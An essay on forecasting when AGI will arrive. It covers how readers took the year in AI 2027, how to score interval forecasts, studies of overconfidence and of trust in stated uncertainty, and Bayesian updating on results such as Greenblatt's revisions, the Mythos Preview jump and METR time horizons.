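Ord says most people take a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median. In March, Kokotajlo's median was four years away. Ord expected almost everyone to hear "4 years" as something like three to five, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's 80% interval. If the named year passes without AGI, the public may write off the forecaster and everyone associated with the forecast. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027.

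### How readers took the year in *AI 2027*

The year in the title of AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely for AGI. When the scenario came out, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, told readers of Astral Codex Ten to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

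Many newspapers treated 2027 as the team's prediction. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The article also quoted Kokotajlo as saying the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published the scenario. Lifland's median for automated coding had moved by only about two years.

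According to AI Futures Project, some newspapers mistook the date on its website for Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's inputs. The group has since changed the display to use Kokotajlo's inputs. It also emailed the publications about their mistakes and received one reply, which denied that anything was wrong with the article.

Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that people focused on the year more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the title. A reader of Ord's essay argued that a year between 2028 and 2030 would have been wiser, because many people will dismiss the whole warning once 2027 has passed. One of the scenario's authors replied that a mode is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team is open about what it represents. The newspaper coverage suggests that many people will see the title without the explanation.

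Publicity aside, a detailed story tends to give an earlier date than the median because it leaves out unforeseen delays. Someone who plans a project step by step may get a total of four months and still expect it to take six. Lifland described a similar difficulty with dramatic events. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any single month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. A story that always takes the most likely next step will therefore contain fewer surprises than real life, including the surprises that cause delays.

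### Scoring a range

Mathematics can settle part of the dispute between wide and narrow ranges. Statisticians use the interval score, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). For an 80% range of dates it is:

score = width in years + 10 × years by which the true date falls outside the range

A lower score is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by 0.2, the probability that the arrival year falls outside an 80% range. The table gives the scores of three forecasts for five possible arrival years, treating a single date as a range with no width.

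| Forecast | 2031 | 2034 | 2036 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2052 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 105 |
| 2028–2032 | 4 | 24 | 44 | 134 | 284 |
| 2030 only | 10 | 40 | 60 | 150 | 300 |

The short range does better than the long one if AGI arrives by early 2034, and much worse if it arrives in the 2040s. The single date does better than the long range only if AGI arrives within two and a half years of it. A date offered as a median should instead be scored by the number of years it misses by, because naming the median minimizes a forecaster's average miss.

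The interval score gives forecasters a reason to publish the range they believe. Moving the end of a range one year later always adds one point to the penalty, and it removes ten if AGI arrives after the new end. The extra year therefore improves the expected score if the forecaster thinks the chance of a still later arrival is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the early end. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should publish a range that leaves, by their own estimate, a 10% chance that AGI arrives before it and a 10% chance that AGI arrives after it. Widening that range to be safe or narrowing it to look bold makes the expected score worse.

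If Ord's range were for the same milestone, it would score 97 for any arrival between 2029 and 2126, which is worse than 2027–2052 would score for any arrival before about 2059. But this comparison depends on measuring width in years. Counted from 2026, Ord's latest date is 33 times as far away as his earliest, and for 2027–2052 the ratio is 26, so the two ranges are almost equally wide in proportion. Forecasters could apply the same formula to the logarithm of the waiting time. The honest 10% and 90% dates would still be the best ones to publish, but different forecasters might score best. With either version, they would have to agree in advance how to score the ranges if AGI never arrives, because the penalty would otherwise grow without limit.

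The more serious limit is that AGI can arrive only once. Suppose one forecaster's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time and another's contain it only 60% of the time. A single hit is weak evidence of which forecaster made it, because the first is only a third more likely to get one. Over 50 separate questions, the first would average 40 hits and the second 30, and the first would rarely score lower. So people have to judge a forecaster's calibration from other questions, preferably ones about AI that they can settle within a year or two.

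Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives some support for using such questions. People who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so a test of their benchmark forecasts is partly a test of their timelines. But a person can expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Two forecasters who differ on this point could predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree by decades about AGI.

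### Why published ranges tend to be too narrow

On questions with known answers, people usually give ranges that are too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students to estimate quantities such as American egg production, giving low and high values with only a 1% chance of the truth lying beyond each. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but about 40% did. After the students saw their results and took another test, the share fell to about 20%, still ten times too high.

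Professionals also give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast in their own field. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from financial executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. A forecast of 2028–2032 that was too narrow by that much should have spanned ten years instead of four. People did much better when they estimated the low and high ends separately than when they gave a range in one step. None of these studies tested AGI forecasters, who have more practice with probabilities than most students. But the executives were badly calibrated even though they could compare their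 forecasts with the market every year, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on the date of AGI.

Readers may make the problem worse by preferring narrow ranges. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people who knew the right answer to choose between two estimates. In one example, the United Nations had 159 members, and the estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. About 90% of people preferred 140 to 150, although only the wider range contained the answer.

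Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In a simple version of their model, people prefer the range with the lower value of:

(distance from the middle of the range to the truth ÷ width) + natural logarithm of width

If AGI arrives in 2036, this gives 2.9 for the range 2028–2032 and 3.4 for 2027–2052. People who judged this way would prefer the short range even though it missed by four years, while the interval score is better for the long range (25, against 44 for the short one). People who cared less about width would choose the long range. Still, a forecaster who wants to please readers has some reason to publish a shorter range than the one they believe.

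### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Experts often worry that the public will think less of them if they admit how unsure they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others also saw a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

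Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The drop for the range was not statistically significant, but the drop for the verbal statement was large. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the range (4.58) as without it (4.55), and lower with the verbal statement (4.19). A second experiment again found less trust in the number after a verbal statement, but no significant loss of trust in the source.

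That second experiment also varied how much uncertainty people saw. Halving the range, or saying "slightly higher or lower", raised trust in the number a little, from 3.75 to 4.06 on average. Doubling the range, or saying "a lot higher or lower", made no significant difference.

These were estimates of present or past facts, and people might judge a forecast differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared how much 2,309 people in Britain trusted estimates of current and predicted deaths from COVID-19. Giving a numerical range had little effect on trust in either case. In the paper's larger study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. Statements of uncertainty without numbers could lower both kinds of trust.

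Other studies are less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single figure. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an analysis of several earlier studies, in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Average trust can therefore stay nearly the same even when people react to ranges in opposite ways.

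The ranges in the trust experiments were also far narrower than Ord's. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate. The widest range in the 12-country study, for the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care, was 10% to 34%. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading, so the results can't show what happens to trust when a predicted year passes without the event.

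Ord thinks a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's March distribution would say that Kokotajlo had "no idea when it will happen", and Ord considers this a pretty good summary. But in the experiments, unquantified statements like this lowered trust. When a reader asked how to explain timelines to people who don't think in statistics, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is no harder to follow, and it gives people two dates to plan around.

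## What one surprising result should do to a forecast

An unexpected result makes a published timeline out of date, and its author has to decide how far to move it. The strength of the surprise is a poor guide. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the move based on what the forecaster believed beforehand and how probable the result was under each possibility.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

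The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis against a rival are the probability of the one divided by the probability of the other. If the rival is simply that the hypothesis is false, a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

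Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 40% chance between 2029 and 2035, and a 40% chance later. A new model then does unusually well on a test. For each period, the forecaster estimates how probable such a score would be if AGI were going to arrive then, and multiplies the original chance by that probability.

| AGI arrives | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
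|---|---|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2028 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 43% |
| in 2029–2035 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 43% |
| after 2035 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 14% |

The products add up to 0.28, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The odds form gives the same answer. Arrival by 2028 was half as probable as arrival after 2035, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, so arrival by 2028 is now three times as probable as arrival after 2035.

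If the probability within 2029–2035 is spread evenly, the surprising result moves the median from early 2034 to early 2030. Before the result, reaching a cumulative 50% required another 30 percentage points after 2028, out of the 40 in that period, which is three quarters of the way through the seven years. After the result, it requires only 7 of the 43 points in that period.

A single test score has moved the median by four years, although it was not very surprising. Its overall probability, the sum of the products, was 28%. A result affects the forecast only through the ratios between its probabilities in the three cases. A result with a 5% probability in all three would be far more surprising, but it would not move the forecast because every likelihood ratio would be 1. Probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would make the result in the table ten times rarer and leave the posteriors unchanged.

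If a result was improbable in every case the forecaster considered, she may have left a case out. Suppose the result had a 5% chance in each of her cases, and she had kept back 2% for the possibility that her whole picture was wrong, in which case the result had a 50% chance. The probability that her picture is wrong then rises from 2% to 17%. She now has more reason to look for a missing case, but no reason yet to prefer an earlier or later date.

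A forecaster who would shorten a timeline after seeing a result has to lengthen it, usually by less, if the result does not appear. If the model in the example had done no better than usual, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the posteriors 11%, 39% and 50%. The median would have moved to the end of 2035, nearly two years later.

### Greenblatt's revision of 2025

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened his timeline for the full automation of AI research and development, largely because very fast progress had not happened that year. He had seen a reasonably strong case for it, because companies could still expand reinforcement learning a great deal. Such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 that month.

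Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, and a single bump from OpenAI's o3 model could account for the difference. The post lowers the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%, which multiplies the odds by 0.53 and 0.82. The same figures are split by period below.

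| Full automation arrives | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| in 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| in 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

He moved ten points out of the early period, five to the next four years and five to everything after. The last column also gives the likelihoods he implicitly used, up to a common factor. He updated as if the year's events were half as probable given automation before 2029 as given automation in 2029–2032, and about equally probable given automation in either of the two later periods.

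His reasons fit that pattern. He thought AI would first have to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. If the length of tasks AI could do doubled every 170 days, as he expected, that was four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, so he gave that about a 25% chance. He thought fully automating research engineering would then probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps three to eighteen months more. Most of the ways he still saw for all this to happen before 2028 involved a large breakthrough.

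But progress that same year also made a plateau soon after GPT-4 less likely. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for raising his 2033 figure, because steady progress made the fast trend in METR's data more trustworthy, but he decided that the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed this. The evidence made both extremes less likely, so it hardly distinguished between the two later periods.

A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, put pressure on Anthropic's profits and did not alarm the public. A company with those aims would release a modest model whether full automation was near or far, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. This argument is somewhat persuasive for GPT-5 alone. Greenblatt replied that most of his revision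 came from the rest of the year and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up. OpenAI's motives for one release would not explain why the other large training runs had produced no very large jump either.

One LessWrong commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* was struck by how heavily everyone relied on METR's time horizons, a single data set that might not imply what people think it does. Another had shortened their timeline over the same months because they expected OpenAI's modest release to draw more companies and money into the race. This commenter disagreed with Greenblatt about what drives progress, and so assigned different likelihoods to the same events.

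### Greenblatt's revision of 2026

In April 2026 Greenblatt moved the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE means software engineering, he raised his probability for the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Part of the rise comes from a slightly easier milestone, because the 30% is for what he calls parity, the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, so the odds of full automation roughly doubled.

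When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, he changed his forecast only a little, because some models are bound to be larger steps than others. Then Claude Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too. Suppose a release this strong has a 50% chance if progress has sped up and a 25% chance if it hasn't. One such release doubles the odds of a speed-up, and two quadruple them, as long as the second isn't strong merely because it builds on the first.

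He had also watched AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the AI could easily check its own work. One was a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about 20 times as long. He also expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026. However, AI's judgement was improving more slowly than its other skills, and he had seen it do a lot of stupid things when he tried to automate research projects.

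Greenblatt notes in a footnote that even an unsurprising result can shorten a timeline. He had expected that, at some stage, each doubling of the time horizon would become easier than the last. For easily checked software tasks, this happened somewhat earlier than his median. He says his timeline would have become shorter even if it had happened exactly at his median, because his forecast had allowed for a very long delay. If a step is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years, the average is 4.3 years. Learning that it took 2, the median, removes more than two years from the expected total.

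After both revisions, his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 was 26%, almost back to the original 25%. But the deadline had been four years away at the start of 2025 and was now less than three, so a similar probability implied faster progress.

### Error, one-off jump or faster trend

Greenblatt was responding to many models. It is harder to know what to conclude from one, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), a newsletter essay, uses the company's chart to estimate scores on its capabilities index, the AECI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points, and Mythos Preview, which came two months later, scored about 161. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

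Such a jump could be a measurement error, a one-off gain or the start of a faster trend. Each should affect a forecast very differently, even though the jump is the same size. Suppose AGI was five years off at the old pace.

| Explanation of the jump | What later models should do | New wait |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | fall back to the old line | 5 years |
| One-off jump | stay about four months ahead of the old line | 4 years 8 months |
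| Lasting pace of 1.86 times the old one | pull further and further ahead | 2.7 years |

The one-off jump shortens the wait by four months, because six months of progress took two. A lasting faster trend divides the whole remaining wait by 1.86, so a forecaster has to account for it even if it is not the most likely explanation. With probabilities of 25% for an error, 50% for a one-off jump and 25% for the faster trend, the average wait falls by about nine months, seven from the faster trend and two from the one-off jump.

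Forecasters had good reason to suspect some error in the score. In the system card describing Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, which left large error bars on the score. The company was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. A forecaster should move only part of the way towards a noisy measurement, by a fraction statisticians call the gain.

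The choice of benchmarks may matter a great deal. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates of the model's score on Epoch's public index put it on the existing trend. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other multi-step tasks that AI does by itself. If he is right, the jump was real but narrower than a general index suggests.

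Todd also thinks Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as the earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can bring future progress forward by training a much larger model, but it can't make its models five times as large every two months. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret.

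For the jump to mark a faster trend, its cause must last. One candidate is that AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers enough to speed up the next model. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace, because compute also limits research. Todd thinks they were closer to 1.6 times as productive, which would make the overall pace about 1.2 times as fast. Mythos Preview also could not have helped with the work that preceded it, and the models that did help were weaker. The jump was three times the usual pace, so it would have been improbable if AI assistance were the only cause.

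Another possible cause is that AI had learned general skills, namely planning and correcting its mistakes, which would carry over to longer and longer tasks. Todd could not rule out either cause of a lasting speed-up, though he found a fluke or an unusually large training run more plausible.

### How the breakpoint changes the pace

The 1.86 in the table depends on where Anthropic chose to start the new trend. Anthropic fits one straight line to its best models before a chosen release, the breakpoint, and another to its best models from that release on. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the speed-up. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and the essay gives the slopes for the two that gave the lowest and highest speed-ups.

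| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up | A five-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2.7 years |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 1.2 years |

Both rows use the same scores. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months and consists almost entirely of the jump. Starting at Opus 4.5 spreads the jump over nearly five months. The essay acknowledges that the 4.28 also fits the scores on the chart poorly, because two months at that pace would be 8.6 months of progress instead of six.

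Anyone who looks for a break just before a surprising point will tend to find a large one. Anthropic therefore repeated its analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a change of trend when it came out. As another safeguard, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well several curves fitted to past data predict results left out of the fit. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This is better evidence that progress accelerated at some point than that it accelerated with Mythos Preview.

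Forecasters could use Anthropic's next models to test the explanations for Mythos Preview's lead. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its size. It was weaker evidence against the explanation that AI-assisted research had produced the lead, because Mythos Preview had little time to help with another model in nine days.

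Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. In its system card, Anthropic reported that the model was modestly ahead of Mythos Preview and above the old line by a similar amount, and concluded that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate. Over two months, the old pace would add 2.6 points, the 1.86-fold pace 4.8 and the 4.28-fold pace 11.2. The modest gain was therefore strong evidence against a lasting 4.28-fold pace, but the error bars were too wide to distinguish the 1.86-fold pace from the old one.

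By November the one-off explanation looked much weaker. Zvi granted that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but argued that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR had included in its report, ruled this out. METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the old pace, close to the lower of the two figures from April. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included.

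### A procedure for the next result

Before a result comes out, a forecaster should write down the number they expect and the readings that would change their forecast. Afterwards, it is too easy to feel that the score was predictable, or to choose the breakpoint that makes it look most dramatic. Todd did this for the months after Mythos Preview, asking whether the model would reach an 80% time horizon of about six hours, whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend, and whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing at its own faster rate or slow to OpenAI's.

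The forecaster next lists the explanations that could produce the result, including dull ones such as a change in the test, and reserves a few per cent of the prior probability for something nobody has thought of. The forecaster then estimates each explanation's prior probability and how likely the result would be if that explanation were true.

For Mythos 5, the earlier split was 25% for an error, 50% for a one-off jump and 25% for a lasting 1.86-fold pace. Suppose the probability that a second model scores about equally far above the old line is 0.2 if the first score was an error, 0.6 after a one-off jump and 0.3 under the faster trend. If the second model does score that high, the probabilities become 12%, 71% and 18%. The average reduction in the five-year wait falls from about nine months to a little under eight, so the second model moves the forecast later by only about a month. The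 0.2 assumes that the error was random. If the benchmarks favoured Anthropic's models, the next one would probably score too high as well, and its score would not reveal the error.

These probabilities are guesses, so it helps to do the calculation twice, once with a low likelihood ratio and once with a high one. A ratio of 2 raises a 20% chance to 33%, and a ratio of 4 raises it to 50%. If the two answers would lead to different decisions, the forecaster needs better evidence about the likelihoods, which outsiders can't always get. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

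Finally, the forecaster has to discount evidence that the forecast already includes. In the first example, the test score had a likelihood ratio of 3 for arrival by the end of 2028 against any later date, which raised the probability from 20% to 43%. Someone who counted the score twice would multiply the odds by 9 and get 69%.

People often count the same number twice when it reappears in another form. METR had not yet measured the time horizon of Mythos Preview, so Todd estimated from its AECI score that the 50% horizon would be about 40 hours. The newsletter essay made a similar conversion and got 87 hours. A forecaster who shortened a timeline because of the AECI jump, and again because of the 40-hour horizon, would have used one set of benchmark scores twice. Evidence that a result is on trend can be double counted too. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the chart showing Mythos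 Preview on trend used Anthropic's own scores, converted to the public scale, so it was not an independent measurement.

Where two pieces of evidence overlap only partly, the rule is:

combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose a company's new coding model does very well on benchmarks, and its revenue then rises sharply. Taken alone, each fact might have a likelihood ratio of 3. But once the benchmark scores are known, higher revenue is likely whether AGI is near or not, so its ratio might be only 1.2. The two together then have a ratio of 3.6 instead of 9.

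A forecast can also account for evidence in advance. If it assumes that a measure will keep doubling every four months, a model that lands on that trend gives no reason to choose a shorter doubling time. More useful AI speeds up AI research, but Greenblatt's timelines already assumed that progress would accelerate as full automation came closer. He could therefore shorten them because AI had become useful earlier than he expected, but not again for the acceleration that normally follows.

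A forecaster can need a major revision without having made a mistake earlier. The forecaster in the first example had made no mistake, and one result with a 28% chance of happening still moved her median by four years. Zvi made only minor changes after METR's November report, because he had already made major ones. He added that anyone who needed a major revision must have made a mistake earlier, but that doesn't follow from the size of the revision.

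## Why an uncertain forecaster should often move further

A forecaster who publishes a range decades wide can reasonably move its centre by years after a single study. The wide range means that the old estimate rests on weak evidence, so a decent new measurement should outweigh it. A forecaster who gives a narrow range is claiming to know the date fairly well already, which is a reason to move less.

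### How large the gain should be

Take a forecaster who expects AGI in *m* years, and a new study, independent of everything she has used so far, that gives *z* years. Her own estimate has variance *P* (the square of its standard deviation) and the study's error has variance *R*. Her new estimate should lie somewhere between the two figures:

new estimate = *m* + *K* × (*z* − *m*)

*K* is the gain. At 0 she ignores the study, and at 1 she adopts its figure. The error of her new estimate is (1 − *K*) times her old error plus *K* times the study's error. Since the two errors are independent, the variance of the new estimate is:

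(1 − *K*)²*P* + *K*²*R*

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *K* is zero, which happens when (1 − *K*)*P* = *KR*. Solving for *K* gives:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

The remaining variance is (1 − *K*)*P*. If her beliefs and the study's errors are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate and variance.

Two forecasters expect AGI in 12 years and differ only in how sure they are. A new study then gives an estimate of 3 years, with a standard error of 5 years.

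| | Unsure forecaster | Confident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before | 10 years | 2 years |
| Gain | 100 / 125 = 0.80 | 4 / 29 = 0.14 |
| New estimate | 4.8 years | 10.8 years |
| Standard deviation after | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |

The confident forecaster moves less even though the study should surprise her more. She expected her figure and the study's to differ by typically about 5.4 years (the square root of 29), and the actual gap of 9 years is 1.7 times that. The unsure forecaster expected a typical gap of 11.2 years, so a gap of 9 years is unsurprising.

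These calculations take the stated standard deviations at face value, but people are often overconfident. The financial executives' 80% ranges contained the actual stock market return only 36% of the time. If their errors were roughly bell-shaped, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%. If the confident forecaster is overconfident to the same degree, her real standard deviation is about 5.5 years, so her gain should be 0.55 and she should move to about 7.1 years. The researchers may be overconfident too. If their standard error is too small by the same factor, the right gain is 0.14 again, because the gain depends only on the ratio of the two variances.

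### Doing the sum on a logarithmic scale

A bell curve is a poor description of a timeline. One centred on 12 years with a standard deviation of 10 gives a 12% chance that AGI arrived before the forecast was made. It is also symmetric, so it has no longer tail towards late dates. Using a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time instead removes the first problem and much of the second, because it treats a wait twice as long as expected and a wait half as long as equally large errors.

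Suppose two forecasters both estimate 12 years, but the unsure one's 80% interval runs from 3 to 48 years and the confident one's from 9 to 16. The study estimates 3 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 6. The unsure forecaster's interval extends 2 doublings either side of its centre, the confident forecaster's 0.42 and the study's 1. We can use these distances in place of standard deviations because only their ratios matter.

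The unsure forecaster's gain is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, as before. The study's figure is two halvings below hers, so she moves 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 halvings, from 12 years to about 4. The confident forecaster has a gain of 0.15, so she moves 0.3 halvings, from 12 years to about 9.8.

The unsure forecaster's new 80% interval runs from about 2.1 to 7.4 years, so its width has fallen from 45 years to about five. Some of that narrowing comes from the move alone, since a factor of four either side of 4 years runs from 1 to 16 years, a width of only 15.

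### Which part of the uncertainty a result concerns

Both calculations assumed that the study measured the arrival date itself, but real studies measure something narrower, such as how fast benchmark scores are rising. A forecaster may also be unsure of the date because she doesn't know whether a shortage of compute will slow progress, or which system would count as AGI.

Let the unsure forecaster's variance of 100 consist of 40 units for the pace of progress and 60 for bottlenecks and definitions, with the two parts independent. A result about pace alone now points to an arrival 9 years earlier than she expected, again with a standard error of 5. The gain applies only to the 40 units:

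gain on pace = 40 / (40 + 25) = 0.62

move = 0.62 × 9 = 5.5 years

remaining variance = 60 + (1 − 0.62) × 40 = 75

Her central estimate falls from 12 years to 6.5, but her standard deviation falls only from 10 years to 8.7. If she had wrongly applied the gain to all 100 units, her central estimate would have fallen to 4.8 years and her standard deviation to 4.5. That mistake distorts the range more than the central estimate. Even if she measured pace perfectly, her standard deviation would still be 7.7 years.

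The split also explains why an uncertain forecaster should often move further, but not always. If only 5 of her 100 units concerned pace, the same result would move her by 1.5 years. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 years, all of it about pace, would move by 4.5 years.

A forecaster with a computer model can estimate how much of the forecast's variance comes from uncertainty about pace by fixing the pace inputs at their central values and checking how much the variance falls. The AI Futures Project publishes such sensitivity tests on its website. It told a reader that the five parameters it displays most prominently are the ones that most influence its results.

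METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 (Kinniment et al.) contained evidence on both parts. The new test suite has much longer tasks than the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A forecaster who had assumed four months should shorten the part of the wait that depends on pace by at most a tenth.

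The models did less well on tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement is a possible bottleneck, so these results still matter even if the doubling time on coding tasks is faster.

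OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own research. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. The average success rate across such tasks can rise quickly while the weakest skill still delays the work.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. At four months per doubling, each tenfold increase takes about 13 months. So a result about the pace of progress in software may carry over to other work and still leave the forecaster with years of uncertainty about when AI will be good enough at that work.

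The forecaster also needs to know why the pace changed, because pace and bottlenecks may not be independent. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so faster progress on such tasks may be little evidence of better judgement. But if progress is faster because AI is already doing much of the research, the result is also evidence that a lack of judgement or compute is not holding research back much, and she should move further than 5.5 years.

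### The error in a single METR reading

To use the formula, a forecaster needs to know the size of the measurement error. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people take to complete a task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. When a model solves most of even the longest tasks, the data barely constrain this length. Lee reports that this happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

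Extra runs on the same tasks provide limited information. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, rather than succeeding about half the time on each. Repeating the tasks with consistent results therefore adds almost nothing. METR needs more long tasks, but building them and timing people on them is expensive.

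The table shows the uncertainty in three models' horizons as months of progress, calculated by multiplying the number of doublings in each range by the doubling time.

| Model | Range for the 50% horizon | Doublings | Months at a 4-month doubling | Months at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 15 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 | 19 |
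| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to 270 hours | 4.6 | 18 | 32 |

The ranges for the two Claude models are 95% intervals. METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, the most its tasks could reliably measure.

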